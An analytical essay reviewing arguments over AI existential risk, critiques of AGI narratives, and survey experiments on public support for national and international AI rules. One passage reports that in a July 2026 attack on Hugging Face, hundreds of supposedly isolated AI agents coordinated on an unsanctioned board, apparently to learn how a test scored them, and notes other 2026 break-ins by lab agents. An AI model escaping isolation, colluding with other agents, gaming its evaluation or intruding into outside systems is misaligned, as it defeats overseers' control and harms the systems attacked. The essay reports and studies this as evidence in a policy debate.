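Sam Altman has written that "the takeoff has started" and that humanity is close to building digital superintelligence, in a passage quoted in Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, objects to this kind of talk in *The AGI Mythology*, arguing that constant promises of artificial general intelligence (AGI) make the industry's current path look unavoidable. If people believe that, they will argue about how to prepare for superintelligence and forget to ask whether anyone should build it.

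In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) looked for an assumption shared by three rival camps. They chose one founding text from each: *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which fears human extinction; Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*; and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which focuses on harm to marginalized groups. They asked what future each text describes, who wins and loses and by what values, what role science and technology play, and whether people can still change the course of AI.

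Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that texts by MIRI, Andreessen and DAIR each present the future as largely fixed unless people adopt the remedy that camp proposes. MIRI regards human disempowerment as virtually certain unless governments create a global "off switch". Andreessen expects abundance as long as regulators don't interfere. DAIR expects AI to entrench inequality unless communities resist.

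Oldenburg and Papyshev give too little weight to the word "unless". A doctor who says an infection will kill her patient unless he takes antibiotics is not a fatalist. By their standard, almost any urgent warning is deterministic, including DAIR's, although DAIR insists that people may refuse to build a technology at all. Three manifestos also can't show how common an attitude is. The finding that each camp leaves room for only one remedy is more useful. A government that hears only of an off switch or a free market may overlook accident reports, trial periods and limits it can adjust later. Oldenburg and Papyshev prefer continuous monitoring and rules that change with experience.

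Bareis and his co-authors used a much larger sample. In September 2024 they searched two databases of academic journals for papers on AI and existential risk and found 233 entries. After they removed duplicates and papers that did not fit, 81 remained, and at least two of them read each one. Many papers compared machines with people and treated AGI as a matter of time without defining it. Some calculated dates or probabilities of catastrophe, which the reviewers think makes guesswork look precise. Almost none discussed the chips, money, energy and politics that any such AI would need. The reviewers recommend checking whether each prediction accounts for these things and whether its author gains from the attention.

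This is a serious criticism of the papers, but it doesn't support everything the reviewers conclude from it. They call catastrophic futures "wishful worries" rather than plausible cases that policymakers must treat as a priority. But bad arguments for a danger don't show that the danger is unlikely, and the reviewers mostly write "many" or "some" without saying how many of the 81 papers made each mistake. They also admit that critical scholars seem to publish in other journals. Oddly, one of their political examples is that Andreessen and others close to JD Vance helped to bring the existential-risk agenda into the center of American policymaking, even though Vance told the Paris summit he had not come to talk about AI safety, and Andreessen's manifesto attacks people who do.

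Writers on international agreements pay far more attention to chips and data centers than those 81 papers do, because inspectors need something they can count. They also can't consistently believe that superintelligence is inevitable, because an agreement could then only delay it. The criticism applies better to the leadership argument that Altman and Amodei made in 2024, which assumed that powerful AI was coming whatever one country did.

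### Whether the premise is scientific

In *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), published in the Journal of Cyber Policy that December, Milton Mueller of the Georgia Institute of Technology calls AGI an illusion that "distorts and distracts digital governance". In an earlier version of his case, summarized in the Internet Governance Project's *Did AGI Write This Paper* (2024), Mueller identifies three mistakes in stories of AI doom. People assume that a machine can have a single, general intelligence like a person's, that it would have human motives such as a wish to survive, and that a system that calculates better than we do would therefore have power over us.

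The dispute over general intelligence continues. After a commentary in Nature declared that language models had already reached AGI, *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (Salvaggio, 2026) objected that the commentary relied on functionalism, roughly the theory that whatever behaves as if it thinks does think. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) observes that AGI has attracted huge investment without a clear definition. The lack of a definition is a problem for a treaty because states can't ban something they can't identify, and Washington has made it worse by calling all AI "superintelligence". But a system can do damage without thinking or meeting any definition of AGI.

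In the July attack on Hugging Face, AI agents pursued an ordinary goal by means their developers had not intended, as the worry about losing control predicts. METR reported in August that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to be isolated, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the test scored them, so the attack can be explained without supposing that they hated people or wanted to live. Software with a fixed goal could likewise seek power because it is useful for that goal. This answers Grba (2025), who sees no reason in *Insidious Imaginaries* why such software would make domination its ultimate purpose.

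The attack does less to undermine Mueller's third point. The agents broke into one company, which then defended itself, and defeating humanity would be far harder.

El Louadi (2025) wrote in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, based on the record up to November 2025, that nobody had observed sustained self-improvement, strategic awareness or misalignment that resists correction, and that catastrophic failures were becoming much rarer every year. That last claim is hard to reconcile with the events of 2026, when agents from leading laboratories got into outside systems several times. He is still partly right about self-improvement. Companies now use their newest models to help build the next ones, which is why Amodei wants a speed limit, but people still direct the work.

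Two of El Louadi's statistics are weaker evidence than they seem. He finds no sudden acceleration in his plot of progress since 2012, but he calculated the line from the growth of computing power, using a formula in which progress is smooth by assumption. He also reports that yearly gains on a well-known multiple-choice test fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while research spending rose almost fivefold. Scores on that test cannot exceed 100, so gains have to shrink near the top. For example, a 3.6-point gain from a score of 90 removes 36 percent of the remaining errors, while a 16.1-point gain from a score of 40 removes only 27 percent.

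Loi and colleagues object to the numbers used to argue from existential risk. They point out that surveys of experts collect personal judgments, and that multiplying even a 1 percent risk by countless future generations makes every present concern look trivial. The first point is correct, but nobody has a better method yet. The second applies only to estimates that count future generations, and Jones's main estimate of how much to spend on safety leaves them out. Loi and colleagues also object that such calculations ignore human rights, but someone who cares about rights may be even less willing to let a company impose that risk on people who never agreed to it.

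### Whether alarm leads to harmful regulation

Mueller also criticizes the argument from a market-liberal position. He fears that the myth of AGI leads to overregulation and central control, which stifle competition. In *Rethinking AI Governance*, Mueller (2025) argues that every problem people attribute to AI arose earlier, with the internet and other forms of computing. He also argues that because AI has no clear boundary, governments that try to control it end up trying to control the whole digital economy, and that some of their plans would require "extraordinary centralizations of power".

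He is right about many present harms, such as online fraud. Even software escaping its author's control has a precedent, since a student's program did so in 1988 and spread across the early internet. But that program couldn't change its plans or recruit others to help. His warning about power is stronger. The American order against Anthropic's models in June, for example, used such power with little explanation. A reporting duty requires far less power, so his objection weighs most heavily against licenses and bans.

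Kayser-Bril expects fear of extinction to protect the industry from regulation, while Mueller expects it to produce too much regulation. By December 2026, after the loudest year of warnings so far, Congress had passed none of the bills before it and Washington relied on a voluntary accord. That outcome fits Kayser-Bril's prediction better than Mueller's, but Trump rejected new rules because he dismissed the warnings, not because they persuaded him.

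### What would show that the argument has captured policy

Critics often cite personal connections as evidence of influence. Loi and colleagues report that Open Philanthropy, a foundation with roots in the effective altruism movement, placed a fellow in Senator Martin Heinrich's office in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy. The placement shows access, but Heinrich was an obvious choice for that role even without the fellow, because he had helped found the Senate's AI caucus in 2019. Better evidence would be a draft law that changed after the fellow arrived, in a direction Heinrich had not favored before. Oldenburg and Papyshev admit that they don't know how such ideas reach policymakers, and suggest interviewing the people involved.

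The content of the rules can also show whether companies have captured the policy. If companies write the tests, pick the testers and escape liability, they have captured it, whatever arguments they used. Evidence that the extinction argument caused the capture would be officials citing extinction when they drop other protections or let the companies decide. The EU's 2026 amendments don't fit this pattern well. They delay duties for high-risk systems, as Kayser-Bril would expect, but the National Law Review reported that they also ban AI-generated intimate imagery, which is a present harm.

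Tech Policy Press' *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* advises policymakers to be doubly suspicious when industry champions a proposal built around AGI. The new Congress can follow this advice in 2027. The critics will have a much stronger case if it adopts the audits and evaluators that the companies have already accepted but leaves out liability for catastrophes. If it makes the companies liable over their objections, lawmakers will have acted on the fear of extinction by passing a law that the industry did not want.

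## What the argument does to public concern and support

Kayser-Bril's complaint that talk of a future catastrophe makes present harms look small is partly a claim about psychology, so researchers can test it. They can also test many campaigners' assumption that warning people about extinction builds support for strict rules and international agreements. Surveys and experiments so far provide little evidence for either idea.

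### The distraction argument

A 2023 editorial in Nature told readers to stop "talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes it alongside critics in the Washington Post, who said that people worried about AI obsess "over one kind of catastrophe to the exclusion of many others". One humanities scholar interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said vivid books make superintelligence very easy to talk about, but that doesn't mean the greatest risk lies there. Some executives agree, including Nick Clegg, then head of global affairs at Meta, who said that current problems with AI deserve our full attention.

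Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, turned this complaint into a formal argument. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- it increases hype about AI and investment in it;
- technology executives dominate the policy debate and argue for self-regulation;
- AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks;
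- political leaders write laws for AI that doesn't exist yet.

The second premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts people from the real harms of today's AI. The conclusion follows from the two premises, so rejecting it means rejecting at least one of them. Swoboda and his co-authors, one of whom works at the Future of Life Institute, doubt both. They ask whether each effect exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether the effect would draw attention away from present harms.

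Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023, but ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation because it could have caused both the investment and the fear. AI executives are prominent in the debate, but tobacco and energy executives were also prominent in the debates about their industries, and they usually played the risks down. The paper argues that companies don't consistently talk about the future. Its evidence is that Google's chief executive publicly called his company's biased image generator unacceptable in 2024 and took the feature offline, but one apology is weak evidence about a whole industry. A better argument is that frightening the public would be a risky way to avoid regulation.

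The paper relies on two American examples for its evidence about legislators. California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes the same year he vetoed the bill on catastrophic risk. President Biden's 2023 order covered bias, fraud and job losses as well as the most powerful models. Both examples are now old, and the European Union's 2026 amendments are a less clear example because they banned one present harm but delayed rules against others.

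Swoboda and colleagues dispute the second premise, arguing that attention isn't a fixed quantity. They cite a 2023 analysis which found that funding for AI ethics organizations had continued and that public interest in AI ethics had held steady or grown. They conclude that the distraction argument is "largely unsupported", though they accept that some trade-offs exist. For example, removing bias from training data might do nothing to prevent extinction.

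This is a fair verdict on the critics' evidence, but it doesn't show that there was no distraction. A parliament that passed four laws on present harms before the warnings about extinction and six afterwards might have passed eight without the warnings. To find out whether the warnings distracted people, researchers need to compare people who heard them with similar people who didn't.

### What headlines about catastrophe do to concern

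Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick convenient results later. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasized its potential benefits.

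Participants were much more concerned about immediate risks than existential ones. Headlines about catastrophe made them more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms. The sample was large enough to detect small changes. With an even split among the three kinds of headline, the margin of error for the difference between two groups would be about a twentieth of a standard deviation. So reading such headlines once is unlikely to distract people much from present harms.

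However, a person can worry about one risk without worrying less about another, while a minister who has time for one AI bill, a foundation with a fixed budget or an editor with one front page has to choose. The experiments did not measure such choices. Researchers could study them by counting the hours that parliamentary committees spent on fraud and bias before and after the extinction statement of May 2023, and comparing countries where newspapers covered the statement heavily with countries where they hardly did.

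Google searches give some evidence of the wider public's attention. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) examined searches from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked when the statement came out but stayed rare throughout, and the Bletchley summit had little effect on them. Searches for "AI suicide" rose much more, after news reports about people who had killed themselves following conversations with chatbots. When the family of a 16-year-old Californian sued in August 2025, searches for "AI regulation" and "AI extinction" also rose.

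If so few people searched for extinction, the subject can't have taken up much of the public's attention. The events of August 2025 even suggest that a present harm can draw attention to the risk of extinction. But search figures are volatile, as the researchers admit, and they don't show what editors or officials were thinking about.

### Which messages would move people to act

Public concern does not always lead to political pressure, and many campaigners want to know what would make people act. Trippenbach and his co-authors tested this on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. They work at the Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public awareness of AI's risks; Blue State, a communications agency; and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each showing four randomly chosen messages. Respondents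 picked the ones that would make them most and least likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. Respondents were more likely to pick messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least persuasive, and existential risk came last overall. The paper's abstract slightly overstates this result by saying that existential risk did worst in every demographic group, since it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

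The result is more credible because the researchers, who describe themselves as part of the community that warns about AI's existential risks, would presumably have been happy to learn that their main message works.

But this method only ranks messages against one another. If the worst message would persuade 4 percent of people to sign a petition, the ranking would be the same whether the best would persuade 6 percent or 60 percent. Each theme also had only three messages, so one clumsy sentence can pull down the average. Mental health scored low mostly because of a single message about a chatbot therapist. The scores also rely on what respondents said they would do. In focus groups, people cared deeply about their jobs but often thought that retraining was their own responsibility, so the most effective theme might produce fewer protests than its score suggests.

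Weapons of mass destruction received a moderate score, so people don't seem to dismiss every warning of mass death. Amodei's example of biological weapons may therefore persuade more people than Bengio's warning about permanent loss of control, although the test didn't include either man's words.

The researchers offer three explanations for why the extinction argument performed weakly: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage more with problems that resemble their own experience. These explanations come from research on other subjects, and the researchers did not test them for AI.

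Lack of concern is a less likely explanation. The paper cites polls in which about 60 percent of people said they were concerned about losing control of AI. In Seismic's own survey of about 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland, 57 percent were concerned about AI's effect on jobs. Most people worry about AI when asked, but the same survey found that they rank it well below war, climate change and unemployment as a problem.

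The paper recommends campaigning on jobs and children for laws that would also help protect against catastrophes. For example, a chatbot's role in a suicide could lead a government to require safety tests and independent audits and to impose liability, and inspectors could later use the same powers on more dangerous systems. It warns that such a campaign might instead end with an age limit for chatbots.

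The advice has a further drawback when the goal is international coordination. A country can protect its children from chatbots and help its displaced workers mostly through its own laws, but it can't rely on those laws for protection from a system that escapes its developer abroad. States therefore have the most reason to act together on the harm described in the message that did worst in the test, and relatively little reason to do so on the harms described in the messages that did best.

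### What kind of rules people want

In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026, *Governing Artificial Intelligence*) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States and asked them directly about international rules. Support for regulating AI averaged 5.3 on a scale from 1 to 7 and was above the midpoint in every country.

The main part of the study was a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between invented proposals whose features vary at random. Each proposal aimed either to protect people's safety or to promote innovation. Either governments or technology companies would develop the rules, which would apply either nationally or internationally. Each person judged nine pairs of proposals, three each on AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. Randomizing the features let the researchers measure how much each one changed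 the probability that someone chose a proposal.

Safety raised that probability by 12.5 percentage points compared with innovation. Government rules raised it by 2.9 points compared with company rules, and international rules raised it by the same amount compared with national ones. These figures are averages, and the results differed greatly between countries. In the table, a negative number means people preferred the second option, and an asterisk marks results not clearly distinguishable from zero.

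| Country | Safety over innovation | Government over companies | International over national |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 22.2 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| Germany | 21.0 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| United States | 16.8 | 2.8 | 0.4* |
| South Africa | 14.2 | −3.0* | 7.0 |
| Brazil | 9.3 | −2.6 | 4.6 |
| India | 3.0* | 1.6* | 5.4 |
| China | 1.3* | 10.5 | −4.0 |

The United States and China, whose consent matters most for controlling advanced AI, were the only countries surveyed where people did not prefer international rules. Americans strongly favored safety but hardly cared whether the rules were national or international. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, although their government has called for a global AI organization.

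Safety also mattered about four times as much as whether the rules were national or international. By the study's estimates, people would choose a national government rule for safety about 56 percent of the time and an international government rule for innovation about 47 percent of the time. An agreement like the G20's 2026 compact on AI and growth would therefore probably be less popular than a national safety law.

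People who considered AI risky or unpredictable, or who expected it to affect them badly, more strongly preferred safety over innovation. Perceived risk had much less to do with whether they wanted international rules, which depended more on whether they thought their country should work with others on global problems even if that meant giving up some sovereignty. People who saw more risk in AI were very slightly less likely to support such cooperation, with a correlation of −0.09.

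This finding suggests that alarm about AI may not by itself produce support for a treaty. A frightened voter may want safer AI without wanting foreigners to help write the rules. The evidence is only a correlation, because the researchers measured how risky people thought AI was and did not try to change it. Someone who hears a good explanation of why the danger crosses borders might react differently from someone who is merely afraid.

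The advantage of international rules also varied with how AI is used, from 5 points in warfare to only about 2 points in the workplace and in policing. Yet the UN's scientific panel and yearly dialogue leave out military AI, the area where people most want states to agree.

The study also found that the preference for safety was 8.5 points weaker among people with high education, high income and a professional or managerial job than among people with none of these. The two groups did not clearly differ on international rules. Ministers and their advisers resemble the first group more than the second, which may help explain why governments emphasize innovation more than their voters do.

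The 2.9-point preference for international rules depended heavily on how many questions people had already answered. It was 2.8 points stronger in the third set of questions than in the first, a change about as large as the average preference itself. The proposals also left out inspectors, penalties and what would happen if a rival cheated, so support for rules "at the international level" is weak evidence of support for Miotti's ban or Belfield's agency.

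### How perceived benefits affect support

Belief in AI's benefits can lead people to support dangerous uses of AI as well as careful ones. For *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch surveyed 9,000 people in China, Taiwan, the United States and six European countries in January 2026. Respondents rated six military uses of AI, from analyzing satellite images to a defense system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. The defense system was the least popular use in every country.

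Support for military AI was strongest among people who expected AI to benefit society, for example through economic growth or better crisis management. This expectation mattered more than whether they generally approved of military force. People who saw great risks in AI, including existential ones, were also more supportive, contrary to the study's hypothesis.

Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some people regard military AI as dangerous but necessary. If so, a warning that AI is powerful enough to end humanity could convince part of the audience that their own army needs it first, which is what Futerman feared from Aschenbrenner's essay. Other explanations are possible. Some people may believe that AI is very powerful, and so expect more good, more harm and more military value from it. Others tend to give high answers to most survey questions. The researchers asked about existing beliefs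 and did not show people different messages, so their results can't distinguish between these explanations.

A German survey suggests that the link between perceived risk and support for regulation is even more complicated. In June 2023, a few weeks after the extinction statement, pollsters working for the federal government asked 1,506 people by telephone whether they saw AI as a risk, an opportunity or both. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, used the answers to build a Bayesian network, a statistical map of which answers help predict others.

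Among the Germans surveyed, support for legal requirements depended strongly on political orientation and on whether people thought the EU's planned rules were too strict, too weak or about right. Lundgren and Tallberg, by contrast, found that being on the left or right made little difference. The two studies measured politics differently. The Germans said how they would vote, while respondents to the later survey gave their views on income equality, public ownership and the government's duty to provide for people. A party's position on AI may influence what its voters think about AI even when their economic views do not.

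The German results also show why it is hard to learn about framing from such surveys. People who want strict rules may notice more risks, or people who notice risks may come to want strict rules. Cremaschi and colleagues fixed some of the directions of influence in advance. For example, their network doesn't allow opinions about AI to influence political orientation. That assumption is reasonable, but it means the network can't show whether fear of AI changes how people vote.

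### Testing danger and benefit together

None of these experiments tests the risk-and-benefit argument itself. Hoes and Gilardi showed people headlines about either risks or benefits and measured their concern. Trippenbach and colleagues tested only messages about risks. Lundgren and Tallberg told everyone about both the benefits and the risks before each set of questions, so they had no comparison group.

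A proper test would divide people at random into four groups that read about the danger, the benefits, both or neither. Researchers could then see whether reading about both wins more support for an agreement than reading about the danger alone. Adding the benefits might raise support by making restraint seem worthwhile, or lower it by reminding people of what they would give up.

How a message connects risk and benefit probably matters too. One version could use the condition claim, that people will get the cures only if AI is safe. Another could use the trade-off claim, that safety will delay some cures. A third could use the exchange claim, which offers other countries a share of the benefits in return for restraint. If the first version won much more support than the second, politicians would be strongly tempted to hide the downsides of an agreement.

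The questions would need to be about specific measures with obvious drawbacks, such as foreign inspectors in one's own country's data centers or a two-year delay to a new cancer drug, because almost anyone can support "international cooperation". The researchers should also ask about an equally strict national law, to tell whether a message increased support for coordination or just for regulation. Some participants should hear the usual reply, that a rival will cheat, since voters would hear it in any real debate.

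Such a study would have to be large. Suppose about half of people support an agreement and the combined message adds 3 percentage points compared with the danger alone, roughly the size of the average preference for international rules. Researchers would need about 4,400 people in each of the two groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the 5 percent significance level. To test whether the combined message adds 3 points more than the sum of its two halves' separate effects, they would need about 8,700 people in each of four groups, or 35,000 in all. That is more than three times the number in Hoes and Gilardi's three experiments.

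They would also need samples of that size in both the United States and China, because an average across many countries could hide indifference or opposition in those two. And they should question the same people again some weeks later. Governments negotiate treaties over years, so a change of mind that disappears within days would be of little use to them.
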